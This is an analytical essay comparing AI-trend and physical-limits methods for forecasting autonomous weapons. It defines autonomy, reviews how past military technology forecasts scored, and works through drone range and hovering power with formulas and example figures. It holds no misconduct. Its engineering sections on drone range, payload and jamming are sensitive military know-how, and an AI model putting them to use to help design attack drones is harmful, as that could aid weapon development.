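# Forecasting military AI by physical limits rather than algorithmic progress

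## Two ways to forecast what autonomous weapons will do

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without a further human decision once someone has switched it on. Forecasts of what these weapons will do matter to defence ministries, which buy equipment years ahead, and to the diplomats in Geneva who have discussed rules for them for more than a decade. Some forecasters infer how fast the weapons will improve from how fast artificial intelligence is improving. Others work out what the machine carrying the software can do, given its battery or fuel tank, warhead, camera and radio.

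An AI-trend forecast predicts what weapons will do by extrapolating progress in AI capability. In an early example, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the signatories wrote that AI had made autonomous weapons feasible "within years, not decades", and noted that they had been described as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, went much further in the 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*. According to Lawfare, Aschenbrenner expected AI to match people at knowledge work as soon as 2027, and expected "a decisive economic and military advantage" for whichever of the United States and China first reached superintelligence. In that argument, superintelligence would lead to better weapons by speeding up research in every field at once.

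Forecasters who start from physical limits first work out what energy, mass, range and sensing allow, and only then consider what software adds. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution takes this approach in an essay for Defense News. Some of the evidence for such forecasts comes from people who work on AI. *UAVs Meet Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of AI-run drones, names battery life and payload among the main bottlenecks and adds that running the AI drains the battery further.

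Few forecasts use only one of these methods. The economics blog Noahpinion describes its 2013 prediction that AI-controlled swarms would be unstoppable if their batteries could sustain long flights, and its *All non-drone militaries are obsolete*, from May 2026, credits both better batteries and better AI. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* attributes cheap precision strikes to the sharp fall in the cost and weight of computing. That is a computing trend, but weight is also one of the quantities a physical-limits forecaster would prioritize.

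An AI-trend forecast is right if weapons become more effective as AI improves, even though airframes and batteries stay much the same. A physical-limits forecast is right if weapons' effect stays below a limit calculated in advance and changes when the hardware changes. Both can be right for a while, because the limit doesn't show when weapons will reach it, and the trend doesn't show at what level their effect will stop growing. The two forecasts conflict only if the trend predicts an effect above the limit. A limit far above anything armies now achieve can be correct but is nearly useless for forecasting.

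### What counts as autonomous

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same words, and ICRC (2026) explains that the surroundings and a general target profile trigger the strike, so the person who launched the weapon cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the capacity to select a target without a human as the core of the definition.

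Governments have been negotiating what that idea covers in a UN group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, the GGE on LAWS. Under the group's *Rolling text* (2025), a system still qualifies when a human has set the parameters of its targets. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. An automatic UN transcript of a session records the chair telling delegates that the agreed wording depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. People planning an attack have determined the targets if they picked out a particular enemy formation, but if they named only a class of targets and the system chooses within it, the system counts as autonomous. A drone that can only follow a vehicle its operator has already chosen does not qualify.

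These definitions are broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that landmines, anti-radiation missiles and missile interceptors have met the American definition for decades. They also describe a much narrower definition in British doctrine, which once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. A forecast that "autonomous weapons will arrive by 2025" was therefore already true under a broad definition when it was made, but false under a narrow one, so a forecast has to specify the degree of autonomy if it is to be scored.

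*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum. For drones, it starts roughly at remote control, where an operator flies the whole way. With terminal guidance, on-board software steers the last part of the flight to a target the operator has already chosen. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) places this "last mile" autonomy among the most constrained forms, and describes another in which the system takes over only if it loses contact with its operator. At the far end of the spectrum, the weapon searches an area and picks its own targets. Long-range anti-ship missiles that can pick a specific vessel out of a group already do part of this.

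Accounts conflict on where the war in Ukraine sits on that spectrum. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, quotes a Ukrainian commander on "fully robotic operations without human intervention". But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, whose figures date from 2024. It found that humans made the engagement decisions and that full autonomy was not yet present. Its account of the first fully unmanned assault, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, explains part of the disagreement, because no infantry took part but people steered the machines remotely. More recently, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reported in July that autonomous attack drones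 were pummelling Russian supply lines.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, usually single-use attack drone that an operator flies through its camera. According to Vernon's *Fighting for Survival*, it weighs a few pounds and has a range of 10 to 30 km. A fibre-optic drone receives commands through a cable it unspools behind it, so it has no radio link to jam. A middle-strike drone flies one way to targets roughly 30 to 200 km away. A long-range drone, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, can fly hundreds of kilometres or more. An interceptor drone destroys other drones in the air. In a swarm, many drones coordinate with one another, rather than each being flown by a separate pilot.

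### A chain of probabilities

A strike succeeds only if a series of steps all succeed, which gives a simple model:

effect = number launched × P(takes off) × P(arrives) × P(finds the target) × P(hits) × P(does enough damage)

Effect here means the expected number of successful strikes. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so P(hits) is the chance of a hit among drones that have taken off, arrived and found the target. The product therefore follows from the chain rule of probability and holds whether or not the steps are independent.

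Take an invented force that launches 1,000 drones against heavy jamming. Nine in ten take off, but only one in twenty of those arrives.

| Case | Takes off | Arrives | Finds | Hits | Enough damage | Successful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Perfect aim | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Better arrival | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90 |
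| Both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 180 |

Perfect aim doubles the effect in either setting, but from a thousand launches it adds nine strikes when almost no drones arrive and ninety when half do. Perfecting a step can multiply the effect by at most one divided by the step's present probability, which is twenty for arrival at the starting point and two for aim. The binding constraint is the limit whose removal would increase a weapon's effect most at a given time. In the example, it is whatever stops drones arriving, until arrival reaches 0.5. At that point, perfecting arrival, aim or damage would each double the effect, so a forecast that still considers only jamming would be out of date.

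Finding the binding constraint in a real war is harder, because several limits can affect the same step. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites one account that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of range. "Range" could mean radio range or battery range. Software that flies the drone without a radio link would help with jamming and radio range but not with battery range, so the same statistic could support either kind of forecast.

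The steps also affect one another. A heavier warhead raises the chance of enough damage but shortens the flight. The product also leaves out effects that involve no strike, such as what an army loses by having to hide. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* describes troops who must disperse, gather briefly to take an objective and disperse again because of the drones overhead.

The effect also depends on the number launched. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian output at about 5,000 units a year in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, roughly a 900-fold increase. If launches rose at the same rate and every probability stayed the same, the effect would also have risen about 900-fold, without better batteries or AI. Actual launches are less certain than output. Noahpinion gives a figure of around 60,000 FPV drones a day for 2026, or about 22 million a year, nearly five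 times what Ukraine built in 2025.

### Three things that people call a limit

Laws of nature set limits that better software cannot change. A hovering drone stays up by pushing air downwards, which takes a minimum amount of power for a given weight, rotor area and air density. No program can keep the drone aloft with less. Similarly, light spreads slightly as it passes through a lens of a given width, and detail finer than that spread never reaches the sensor.

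Engineering values change slowly. The main one for drones is specific energy, the energy stored per kilogram of battery or fuel. Chemistry sets an upper limit, and commercial cells are below it but gradually improving. A forecaster can extrapolate such a value, with some error, but has to attach a date to it.

A shortage of money, factories or people can disappear within a few years, as the Ukrainian production figures suggest. It can also return quickly, for example when a supplier cuts off exports, as China did by banning sales of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine, according to CSIS. Software can directly ease some shortages. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to operate drones with autonomous features in thirty minutes to a day, whereas they once needed extensive flight hours. If an army is limited mainly by a lack of trained pilots, AI can ease that limit without any physical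 change.

Mixing these up produces bad forecasts in both directions. The claim "small drones cannot fly 200 km" describes one design with one sort of battery, not a physical limit. In an interview with Noahpinion, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, contrasted a reach of about forty kilometres with two to three hundred for fixed-wing drones. Designers achieved the longer range by changing the aircraft. Jamming and air defence fit none of the three descriptions well, because physics limits what they can do but an opponent decides how much of them to deploy.

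### Frontier models and the AI on a drone

The AI that steers most attack drones is a small vision network, a program trained to recognise and follow objects in a camera image. CSIS describes modules, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that hold a cheap chip, its software and sometimes a camera. Developers train small models on small datasets so that they can run on these chips, which must process thirty or more frames a second to analyse live video. A Ukrainian defence ministry team that analyses drone footage on the ground also prefers small models, having found several specialised ones much more accurate than one comprehensive model.

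Frontier models are a different kind of system. As of December 2026, the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. AI also writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research.

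Little of that ability is aboard an FPV drone. It can reach the drone indirectly, through faster programming or general advances in computer vision, and Ukrainian engineers already build on open-source vision models. But a chart of frontier capability is only an indirect measure of the drone's software, and it does not measure adoption at all. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year.

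CSIS names the immaturity of the technology, and of AI in particular, as the main reason that full autonomy was missing from the battlefield. This supports using AI trends to forecast when drones will choose their own targets, provided the trends are for models that fit on the drone. How many more targets the drones will then destroy depends on the rest of the chain.

### Evidence that could favour one method

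The cleanest test would change the software while keeping the airframe fixed, or the reverse. CSIS comes close to the first test, reporting that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful engagements from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. If that gain holds across units and over time, it is strong evidence for the importance of software, and it came from small models on cheap chips. However, the figures come from interviews, some of them with firms that make such systems. Ukrainian units have also moved from 7-inch propellers to 9- and 10-inch ones so that their drones can carry more and fly further. If successful strikes rose after that change, with the same software, that would support the physical-limits method.

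Records of why individual sorties failed would be even better, because they show which step in the chain is weakest. First-hand accounts help with this, such as *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), by a volunteer who spent six months on an FPV team.

Trends over the whole war are weaker evidence because output, AI and tactics all changed together. In *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, an analyst attributes Ukraine's better defence partly to improved use of drones, but much more to combining them with infantry, artillery and other tools. Opponents also adapt, and the Modern War Institute at West Point observes that advances in jamming, air defence and deception are matching the improvements in drone autonomy. A flat success rate could therefore mean either that better AI had no effect or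 that it helped a good deal but the other side's countermeasures offset the gain.

Forecasts that give a date and make a definite claim avoid some of this difficulty, because anyone can check them later. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) checked old predictions about weapons and found that, in all but a few cases, it was easier than one might expect to judge how ready a military technology had become.

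## How past forecasts of military technology turned out

In the 1990s, American defence analysts argued over whether a "revolution in military affairs" was about to happen. They meant a change in how armed forces organise, equip themselves and fight, on the scale of the changes in the 1930s and 1940s that brought blitzkrieg, carrier warfare and nuclear weapons. The Gulf War of 1991 had encouraged the idea. Some advocates wanted the United States to reduce its overseas presence and combat forces to pay for more research and new kinds of weapon.

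Advocates of a revolution in military affairs often cited Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles roughly every 18 to 24 months. O'Hanlon recalls in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* that they tended to expect similar progress in other fields, such as rocketry, bioengineering and ground combat vehicles. They extended a real, steep trend in computing to things that were not computers, and forecasts based on AI trends use similar reasoning.

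O'Hanlon, who had studied physics, doubted several of these forecasts. Some people expected new sensors to make the oceans transparent, although seawater absorbs light and radio waves within a short distance. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *War in Taiwan*, he also recalled plans for tanks a quarter of the usual weight, and for vehicles that would cross rugged terrain at 125 miles per hour by 2010. Trends in engines and armour gave little reason to expect either.

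### One technology at a time

In a book published in 2000, *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare*, O'Hanlon divided military technology into 29 categories and forecast how far each would advance by 2020. O'Hanlon explains the method in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, a paper from 2018. It has three steps:

1. Use basic physics to work out what is possible.
2. Read the scientific, engineering and defence literature to see what laboratories are likely to produce within 20 years.
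3. Take the resulting estimates to experts, including some at the main American weapons laboratories, and revise them.

The 20-year period was chosen because large weapons take about that long to develop. Much of what will be in service at the end of the period is therefore already in a laboratory at the start.

Ships show how the physics step works. Large warships travel at around 30 knots, much as they did a century ago, because drag grows faster than speed. O'Hanlon cites an estimate that a transport ship capable of 55 knots would need perhaps four to eight times the power of today's large transport ships and carry a quarter of the payload.

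Each category received one of three grades. "Moderate" meant an improvement of a few per cent, or at most about 20 per cent, in something like speed, range or lethality. "High" meant an improvement of perhaps 50 to 100 per cent. "Revolutionary" meant the technology would do important battlefield tasks that nobody could attempt at the start of the period. O'Hanlon calls the terms subjective and somewhat imprecise.

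In 2000, O'Hanlon gave the top grade only to computer hardware and computer software. He expected high change in eight categories: robotics, radio communication, laser communication, sensors for chemical agents, sensors for biological agents, biological weapons, nonlethal weapons and radio-frequency weapons. He expected moderate change in the other 19, which included engines, fuels, explosives, armour, ships and most sensors. He graded all 29 again in 2018, two years before the forecast period ended.

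| Grade in 2000 | Categories | Unchanged in 2018 | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 19 | 3 | 7 |

O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus. The book's main argument, that no broad revolution was at hand, had held up well by 2018, but the individual grades are less impressive. A forecast of "moderate" for every category would have matched 24 of the 29 revised grades, while O'Hanlon matched 19. It would also have been off by a total of eight steps, compared with his ten. That forecast would have been nearly worthless, because it would have missed all three technologies that turned out to be revolutionary, two of which O'Hanlon had named. But it shows how easily a forecaster can score well by predicting little change.

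The method seems to have worked better when it relied on physical barriers or mature technology. Most of the 19 moderate grades rested on one of these, and 17 stood. The eight high grades depended more on promising research, and none stood. For example, O'Hanlon had hoped that lasers might identify a chemical agent from a distance, or that detectors might match a pathogen's DNA against a large database. By 2018 most deployed detectors still looked for one agent at a time and were often slow and unwieldy. Microwave weapons had also done well in laboratories but achieved very little in the field.

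Some of the grades depended on what O'Hanlon chose to measure. He kept optical and infrared sensors at "moderate" because light still cannot pass through soil, metal or much water. Yet he also reports that infrared detectors had become up to 100 times more sensitive in 20 years, as measured by the number of pixels in the array. A drone pilot looking for a truck in an open field benefits greatly from extra pixels and hardly needs a camera that can see through walls. He also kept jet engines at "moderate", although new fighter engines had about twice the thrust of those a generation older, a gain that would be "high" on his own scale.

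### Why O'Hanlon underestimated robots

In all three categories that O'Hanlon raised (radar, missiles and robotics), much of the progress came from electronics. Radar satellites became better at tracking moving objects largely because algorithms improved. Air-to-air missiles gained some speed and range, but much of the innovation was in their sensors and in the contest with countermeasures. Robots improved because processors had become small enough to guide them.

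O'Hanlon had expected the progress in computers, but he had not foreseen how much would change once small computers went into many kinds of machine at once. He blames his habit of examining technologies one by one. Demand also mattered, because after the attacks of September 2001 American forces wanted expendable aircraft that could search for members of al-Qaeda and strike them. By 2018 the Department of Defense had about 20,000 unmanned vehicles. The US Air Force had flown unmanned aircraft in the 1990s but preferred to leave weapons to crewed planes. O'Hanlon told ChinaTalk that the CIA made the decision to arm the unmanned ones.

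This error is the most serious for anyone who forecasts from physical limits, because the forecasts for the parts were mostly right. Engines, fuels and explosives did advance only moderately. But armed drones became revolutionary by O'Hanlon's own grading, because a machine with ordinary engines and explosives could now watch a place for hours and strike targets there. In the chain of probabilities, this raised the chances of finding and hitting a target without any great advance in the physical components. O'Hanlon concedes that his reasoning always allowed that a few fast-moving technologies could in theory link existing weapons in new ways, though in 2000 he thought this unlikely.

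The other large miss was outside the 29 categories. Armed forces had put computers into nearly everything they owned, which made nearly all of it open to hacking. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2017 that it could confidently vouch for the computer security of almost no major American weapon system. O'Hanlon thinks this vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the period.

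### The forecast for 2020 to 2040

In his forecast for the next two decades, O'Hanlon kept the 29 categories and added ten, including artificial intelligence, offensive cyber operations and battery-powered engines. The 2000 list included fuels, jet engines and internal-combustion engines but not batteries, which now power most small attack drones.

He expected more change than in the previous 20 years. Computers, robotics and artificial intelligence would keep advancing fast, and swarms might "truly come of age". Lasers, reusable rockets, hypersonic missiles and rail guns, which fire a projectile with electromagnetic force, might also progress quickly, but he did not expect the same of most sensors and large vehicles.

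Six years into the period, the emphasis on robotics looks right, and if anything too cautious. In 2018 O'Hanlon noted that quadcopters costing hundreds of dollars could fly about a kilometre, while drones that could fly 100 km cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. FPV drones now reach 10 to 30 km, and Ukraine builds millions of them a year. Pilots fly most of them one at a time, though, so drones are now used in large numbers but swarming is not yet mature. O'Hanlon also cited General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought the United States might be about a decade from being able to build a robot that decided when to shoot and whom to kill. The reports of autonomous attack drones in Ukraine in July 2026 fit that timetable fairly well, although Selva was talking about American technology.

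O'Hanlon's forecast about rail guns has done worse. He wrote that they might soon replace traditional guns on some large ships, but the US Navy halted its programme in 2021. His central forecast will be hard to score even in 2040, because he wrote that all these changes "may or may not add up to a revolution".

### Eighty-one forecasts scored by other people

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, relied on other people to assess the forecasts, whereas O'Hanlon had assessed his own. Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000: O'Hanlon's book, a magazine article, a think-tank report, an Army study called Army After Next, and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. O'Hanlon's book supplied 33 of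 the statements, more than any other source, so this assessment overlaps with his.

Kott and Perconti reduced each forecast to a claim that some technology would exist by 2020, dropping the author's caveats. They left out vague statements and those purely about naval or air operations. Ten senior Army scientists then scored the claims in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and each claim received at least four scores. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

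Kott and Perconti judged technologies by readiness. A technology passed if someone, anywhere in the world, had built a complete system and qualified it in tests, had put it on sale, or was using it, even experimentally. They preferred this to measuring how widely armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on politics and on whether a war happens.

The mean score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements scored at least 0.5. The table gives each category's mean and the number of statements the paper's appendix lists under it.

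| Category | Statements | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons fired at targets in direct view | 9 | 0.50 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of view | 12 | 0.75 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |

The first four categories, which concern physical effects, contain 43 statements with a mean score of 0.65. The three information categories contain 38, with a mean score of 0.87. If a score of 0.5 or higher counts as a success, 30 of the 43 physical forecasts succeeded, as did 36 of the 38 information forecasts. If the two kinds were equally easy to forecast, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 trials. If a score of exactly 0.5 counts as a failure instead, the gap is smaller and the probability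 is about 1 in 30.

### Physical forecasts mostly promised too much

A mean of 0.65 across 43 statements implies that the physical forecasts lost about 15 points out of a possible 43. Only four of those statements predicted that something would not happen. In them, O'Hanlon ruled out laser weapons and electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms, battery-driven battlefield vehicles, and tanks lighter than those of the 1990s. These four could account for at most four of the lost points, so about 11 must have come from forecasts of things that had not arrived, or had arrived only in part. At least seven in ten of the lost points therefore came from predicting too much progress.

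Some of these promises look extravagant now. Army After Next expected a combat vehicle that would move through folds in the ground without touching it. It also expected an aircraft to pick up a light combat vehicle with its crew inside and carry it more than 1,500 km at up to 200 km/h. Neither was in service by 2020.

The lowest-scoring category, weapons fired at targets in direct view, scored low partly because four of its nine statements form two contradictory pairs. Peters and the magazine writer expected an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. Peters also expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, and O'Hanlon expected none. At most one statement in each pair could be true, so at least two of the roughly four and a half points lost in this category would have been lost however the technology developed.

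Both O'Hanlon and the more enthusiastic forecasters seem to have been wrong about lasers. O'Hanlon had expected too little progress, since he reported in 2018 that small lasers had been put on ground vehicles. The enthusiasts had expected too much, since a prototype of the laser meant to defend a fighter aircraft was not due until 2021. O'Hanlon was right about electromagnetic guns, because rail guns were still an emerging technology.

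The usual error was to expect too much of machines, which gives some support to forecasting by physical limits. But forecasters who rely on those limits can expect too little of information technology. O'Hanlon also predicted that networks would lack the capacity to distribute images on the battlefield, which is hard to reconcile with a war in which pilots steer millions of drones by live video.

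### Other forecasts, and a much harsher score

In 2002 Richard Albright reviewed technology forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. Albright's explanation was that computing and communications equipment was already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend an existing trend.

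This supports part of the case for AI-trend forecasts. A long, steady trend in computing does seem to be a good guide to what computers will do later. It is much less useful for forecasting tanks, and Albright's figures suggest that the people who forecast computers well had no similar success elsewhere. Some of the information forecasts were also easy. The 81 statements included predictions that computers would be widely used on the battlefield and that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light at once, would be available.

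In a 2013 study, Fye and colleagues found far lower accuracy. Technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded about 38 or 39 per cent of the time, and those for 11 years or more only 14 per cent of the time. The difference is probably mainly due to their stricter test, which required the event to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would have passed only if the technology appeared between 2014 and 2026. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a technology that appeared in 2005 would also have counted as a success. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts for more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so their 14 per cent figure does not cover quite the same range.

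Forecasters are apparently much better at predicting which technologies will exist than when they will arrive. The timing matters to a defence ministry, which wastes money if it buys a weapon ten years too early and may lose a war if it buys it ten years too late.

### An 800-year trend in small arms

If steady trends make forecasting easier, it is worth asking whether weapons have any. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, examined more than 120 weapons that one foot soldier could carry and use, from the longbow to the assault rifle. The energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon follows no regular trend over the centuries, and neither do range or rate of fire taken separately. A combination of four measures does:

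index = constant × V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

V is the speed of the projectile as it leaves the weapon, M its mass, D the effective range and R the maximum rate of fire. Since about 1200, the logarithm of this index has risen with the square of the time elapsed, so the index has grown faster than exponentially.

Two weapons in the data show how the index captures improvements that a measure of energy alone would miss. The Brown Bess musket of 1722 had an effective range of 75 metres and fired three rounds a minute, while the M27 assault rifle of 2008 has a range of 550 metres and fires up to 700 rounds a minute. The rifle's index is about a thousand times higher, although its bullet carries about half the energy of the musket ball.

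The regularity comes partly from the method, because Kott and colleagues chose the exponents so that the index would follow a smooth curve. They leave open whether the index measures performance at all. When they assumed ordinary exponential growth instead, the exponent for rate of fire fell almost to zero, which they considered implausible.

They also extended the curve to 2050, where it gives an index roughly six times that of the best weapon in their data. To see whether this was feasible, they added up the improvements that current research might bring. Faster and heavier bullets accounted for less than a third of the total on the logarithmic scale. More than two thirds came from longer effective range, which they expected computerised aiming to provide, so most of the expected progress depends on software even though the forecast is built from speed, distance and mass.

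### What these scores leave out

Readiness doesn't measure how many of a weapon an army will have or how much difference the weapon will make. Three of the five sources in Kott and Perconti predicted that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. Under the readiness test, one qualified system is enough for that prediction to count as true, and millions of drones would not raise its score. None of the 81 statements mentions cost.

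The scoring also measures only how many predictions came true, not how many important developments forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and point out that failing to foresee a weapon can be as harmful as expecting one that never appears. O'Hanlon's omission of computer vulnerability, for example, would not have lowered his score.

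A forecast about effects is riskier. T. X. Hammes made one in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap* (2020), shortly before the full-scale war in Ukraine. He argued that many cheap weapons would challenge the few expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles that large armed forces rely on. Hammes asked what would happen when cheap drones, new manufacturing methods, small satellites and task-specific AI matured together, whereas O'Hanlon had taken technologies separately. His forecast covered 2020 to 2025 for the technologies themselves and 10 to 20 years for their combined effect on operations, so some of it is not yet due.

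Hammes predicted that ground forces might face thousands or even tens of thousands of autonomous drones. Together with mines and precision artillery, the drones could create a deep zone in which neither side could move, and the result might resemble the trench warfare of the First World War. Defenders would benefit most, because they could hide until they fired, while attackers would reveal themselves by moving. He thought large bases would lack this advantage because they are too conspicuous to hide, and he warned that drones launched from ordinary shipping containers could attack them.

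Much of this has held up. At the time, the American example of a cheap attack drone was the Switchblade, of which the United States had sent just over 4,000 to Afghanistan since 2011. In 2025 Ukraine produced about a thousand times as many FPV drones. Drones overhead do force soldiers there to disperse. In June 2025 Ukraine also launched small drones from trucks deep inside Russia and hit bombers parked at their bases.

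Hammes expected autonomy too early. He wrote in 2020 that designers were clearly mastering autonomous navigation and target identification, and he regarded truly autonomous drones as the way to operate in large numbers. Drones came into use in large numbers while humans still piloted them, and according to interviews from 2024, there was no full autonomy on the battlefield. A forecaster who expected drones to matter only once the AI was ready would have been years late.

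Hammes's boldest claims about materials have fared worst. He cited reports of nanotechnology-based explosives ten times as powerful as conventional ones, and expected similar methods to increase battery storage dramatically. Two years earlier, O'Hanlon had forecast that nanomaterials would probably improve explosive power and battery storage by no more than 50 to 100 per cent by 2040, and only where cost allowed.

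## Energy and range

Hammes and O'Hanlon disagreed about how fast batteries would improve. The rate matters because a drone's range depends on specific energy, the energy stored per kilogram. *Electric Propulsion*, a chapter of a university textbook from Eaglepubs, gives 0.22 to 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for the lithium-ion batteries in practical aircraft and about 12 for jet fuel, or about 50 times as much.

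Combustion engines lose part of fuel's advantage as heat. According to the textbook, a typical combustion engine turns about 25 per cent of the fuel's energy into work at the shaft, while electric motors commonly reach 80 per cent or more. Hepperle's *Electric Flight* puts the efficiency from stored energy to propeller thrust at 73 per cent for a battery aircraft and 39 per cent for a turboprop. After these losses, fuel still delivers roughly 15 to 27 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries.

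### Two range formulas

An aircraft in level flight has to overcome drag. Its lift-to-drag ratio compares the weight it holds up with the drag it pays for doing so, so an aircraft with a ratio of 10 needs a forward push equal to a tenth of its weight. The energy for a flight is that push multiplied by the distance. Setting this equal to the useful energy in the battery gives the range:

R = (e / g) × η × (L/D) × f

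Here e is the battery's specific energy, g the acceleration due to gravity, η the share of the energy that becomes thrust, L/D the lift-to-drag ratio, and f the battery's share of the take-off mass. The first term, e/g, is the height to which a battery could lift itself if it wasted no energy, about 73 km for a battery with 200 watt-hours per kilogram.

Total mass cancels out of the equation for a battery drone's range. A drone ten times as heavy, with the same proportions and efficiency, flies no further, although it carries a much bigger warhead.

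Fuel needs a different formula because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns. The last kilogram of fuel carries a lighter machine than the first and so takes it further. Adding up all these small stretches produces a logarithm, and the result is the Breguet equation:

R = (e / g) × η × (L/D) × ln(mass at take-off / mass at landing)

If fuel makes up 30 per cent of take-off mass, the logarithm in the range equation is 0.36 rather than 0.30, so an aircraft that burns off its fuel flies about a fifth farther than one that carries the same mass to the end. For fuel, e/g (specific energy divided by gravitational acceleration) is about 4,400 km.

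Neither formula contains a term for intelligence. Software can choose a better route or speed and let designers leave out a heavier part, but it cannot add energy.

### Why hovering takes so much power

The minimum power a drone needs to hover, for a weight W, air density ρ and total rotor area A, is

P = W^(3/2) / √(2ρA)

For a 2 kg drone with 0.2 square metres of rotor area at sea level, the formula gives a minimum power of 124 watts. Doubling the weight with the same rotors multiplies the power by 2.8. Real rotors need more than the minimum, so *Stochastic Coded Offloading Scheme for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle-Assisted Edge Computing* (2022) adds a correction and a separate term for blade drag.

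A wing supports the same weight with much less power because it pushes down more air each second. The 2 kg drone's rotors move about 1.6 kg of air a second. By the usual textbook approximation, a wing one metre across, travelling at 25 metres a second, deflects about 24 kg a second. The wing can therefore push the air down more slowly. Because the energy of moving air grows with the square of its speed, holding up the same 2 kg takes only about 8 watts. Overcoming the drag of the wing and body takes additional power.

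A multirotor is more efficient flying forwards than hovering, because its rotors keep moving into fresh air. But it has no wing and its body is seldom streamlined, so its effective lift-to-drag ratio is low.

### Three worked cases

The table applies the formulas to three generic aircraft. The inputs are assumed round numbers, and the two winged aircraft differ only in how they store and use energy.

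| Aircraft | Specific energy (Wh/kg) | Efficiency | Lift-to-drag ratio | Battery or fuel share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery multirotor | 200 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.35 | 31 km |
| Battery fixed-wing | 200 | 0.60 | 8 | 0.30 | 106 km |
| Small piston aircraft | 12,000 | 0.15 | 8 | 0.30 | 1,900 km |

Adding a wing roughly triples the range, even though the battery makes up a slightly smaller share of this winged drone's mass. Replacing the battery with petrol increases the range by another factor of 18. That factor combines 60 times the specific energy, a quarter of the efficiency and the gain from the drone getting lighter as it burns fuel.

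These are one-way flights in still air that use all the stored energy. A multirotor that flies at 60 km/h loses a third of its range to a 20 km/h headwind.

### How the published ranges compare

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $500 Vyriy FPV drone just flew 110 km* (2026) gives a range of about 19 km for a basic FPV drone and up to 70 km for some more expensive ones. Militarnyi's *VYRIY Develops MAX 15 FPV Drone to Strike Russian Fortifications* reports that a large 15-inch model can carry up to 8 kg as far as 30 km, or 50 km in favourable conditions. The generic multirotor's 31 km is consistent with ordinary designs, but the best ones fly farther.

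The Hornet, a battery-powered, fixed-wing middle-strike drone made in America, is a better test because Russian troops have recovered many wrecks. Based on their analyses, *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) gives a take-off weight of about 15 kg, including 5 kg for the empty airframe and up to 5 kg for the payload. That leaves about a third of the weight for batteries. The published capacity and weight of one battery pack imply about 227 watt-hours per kilogram.

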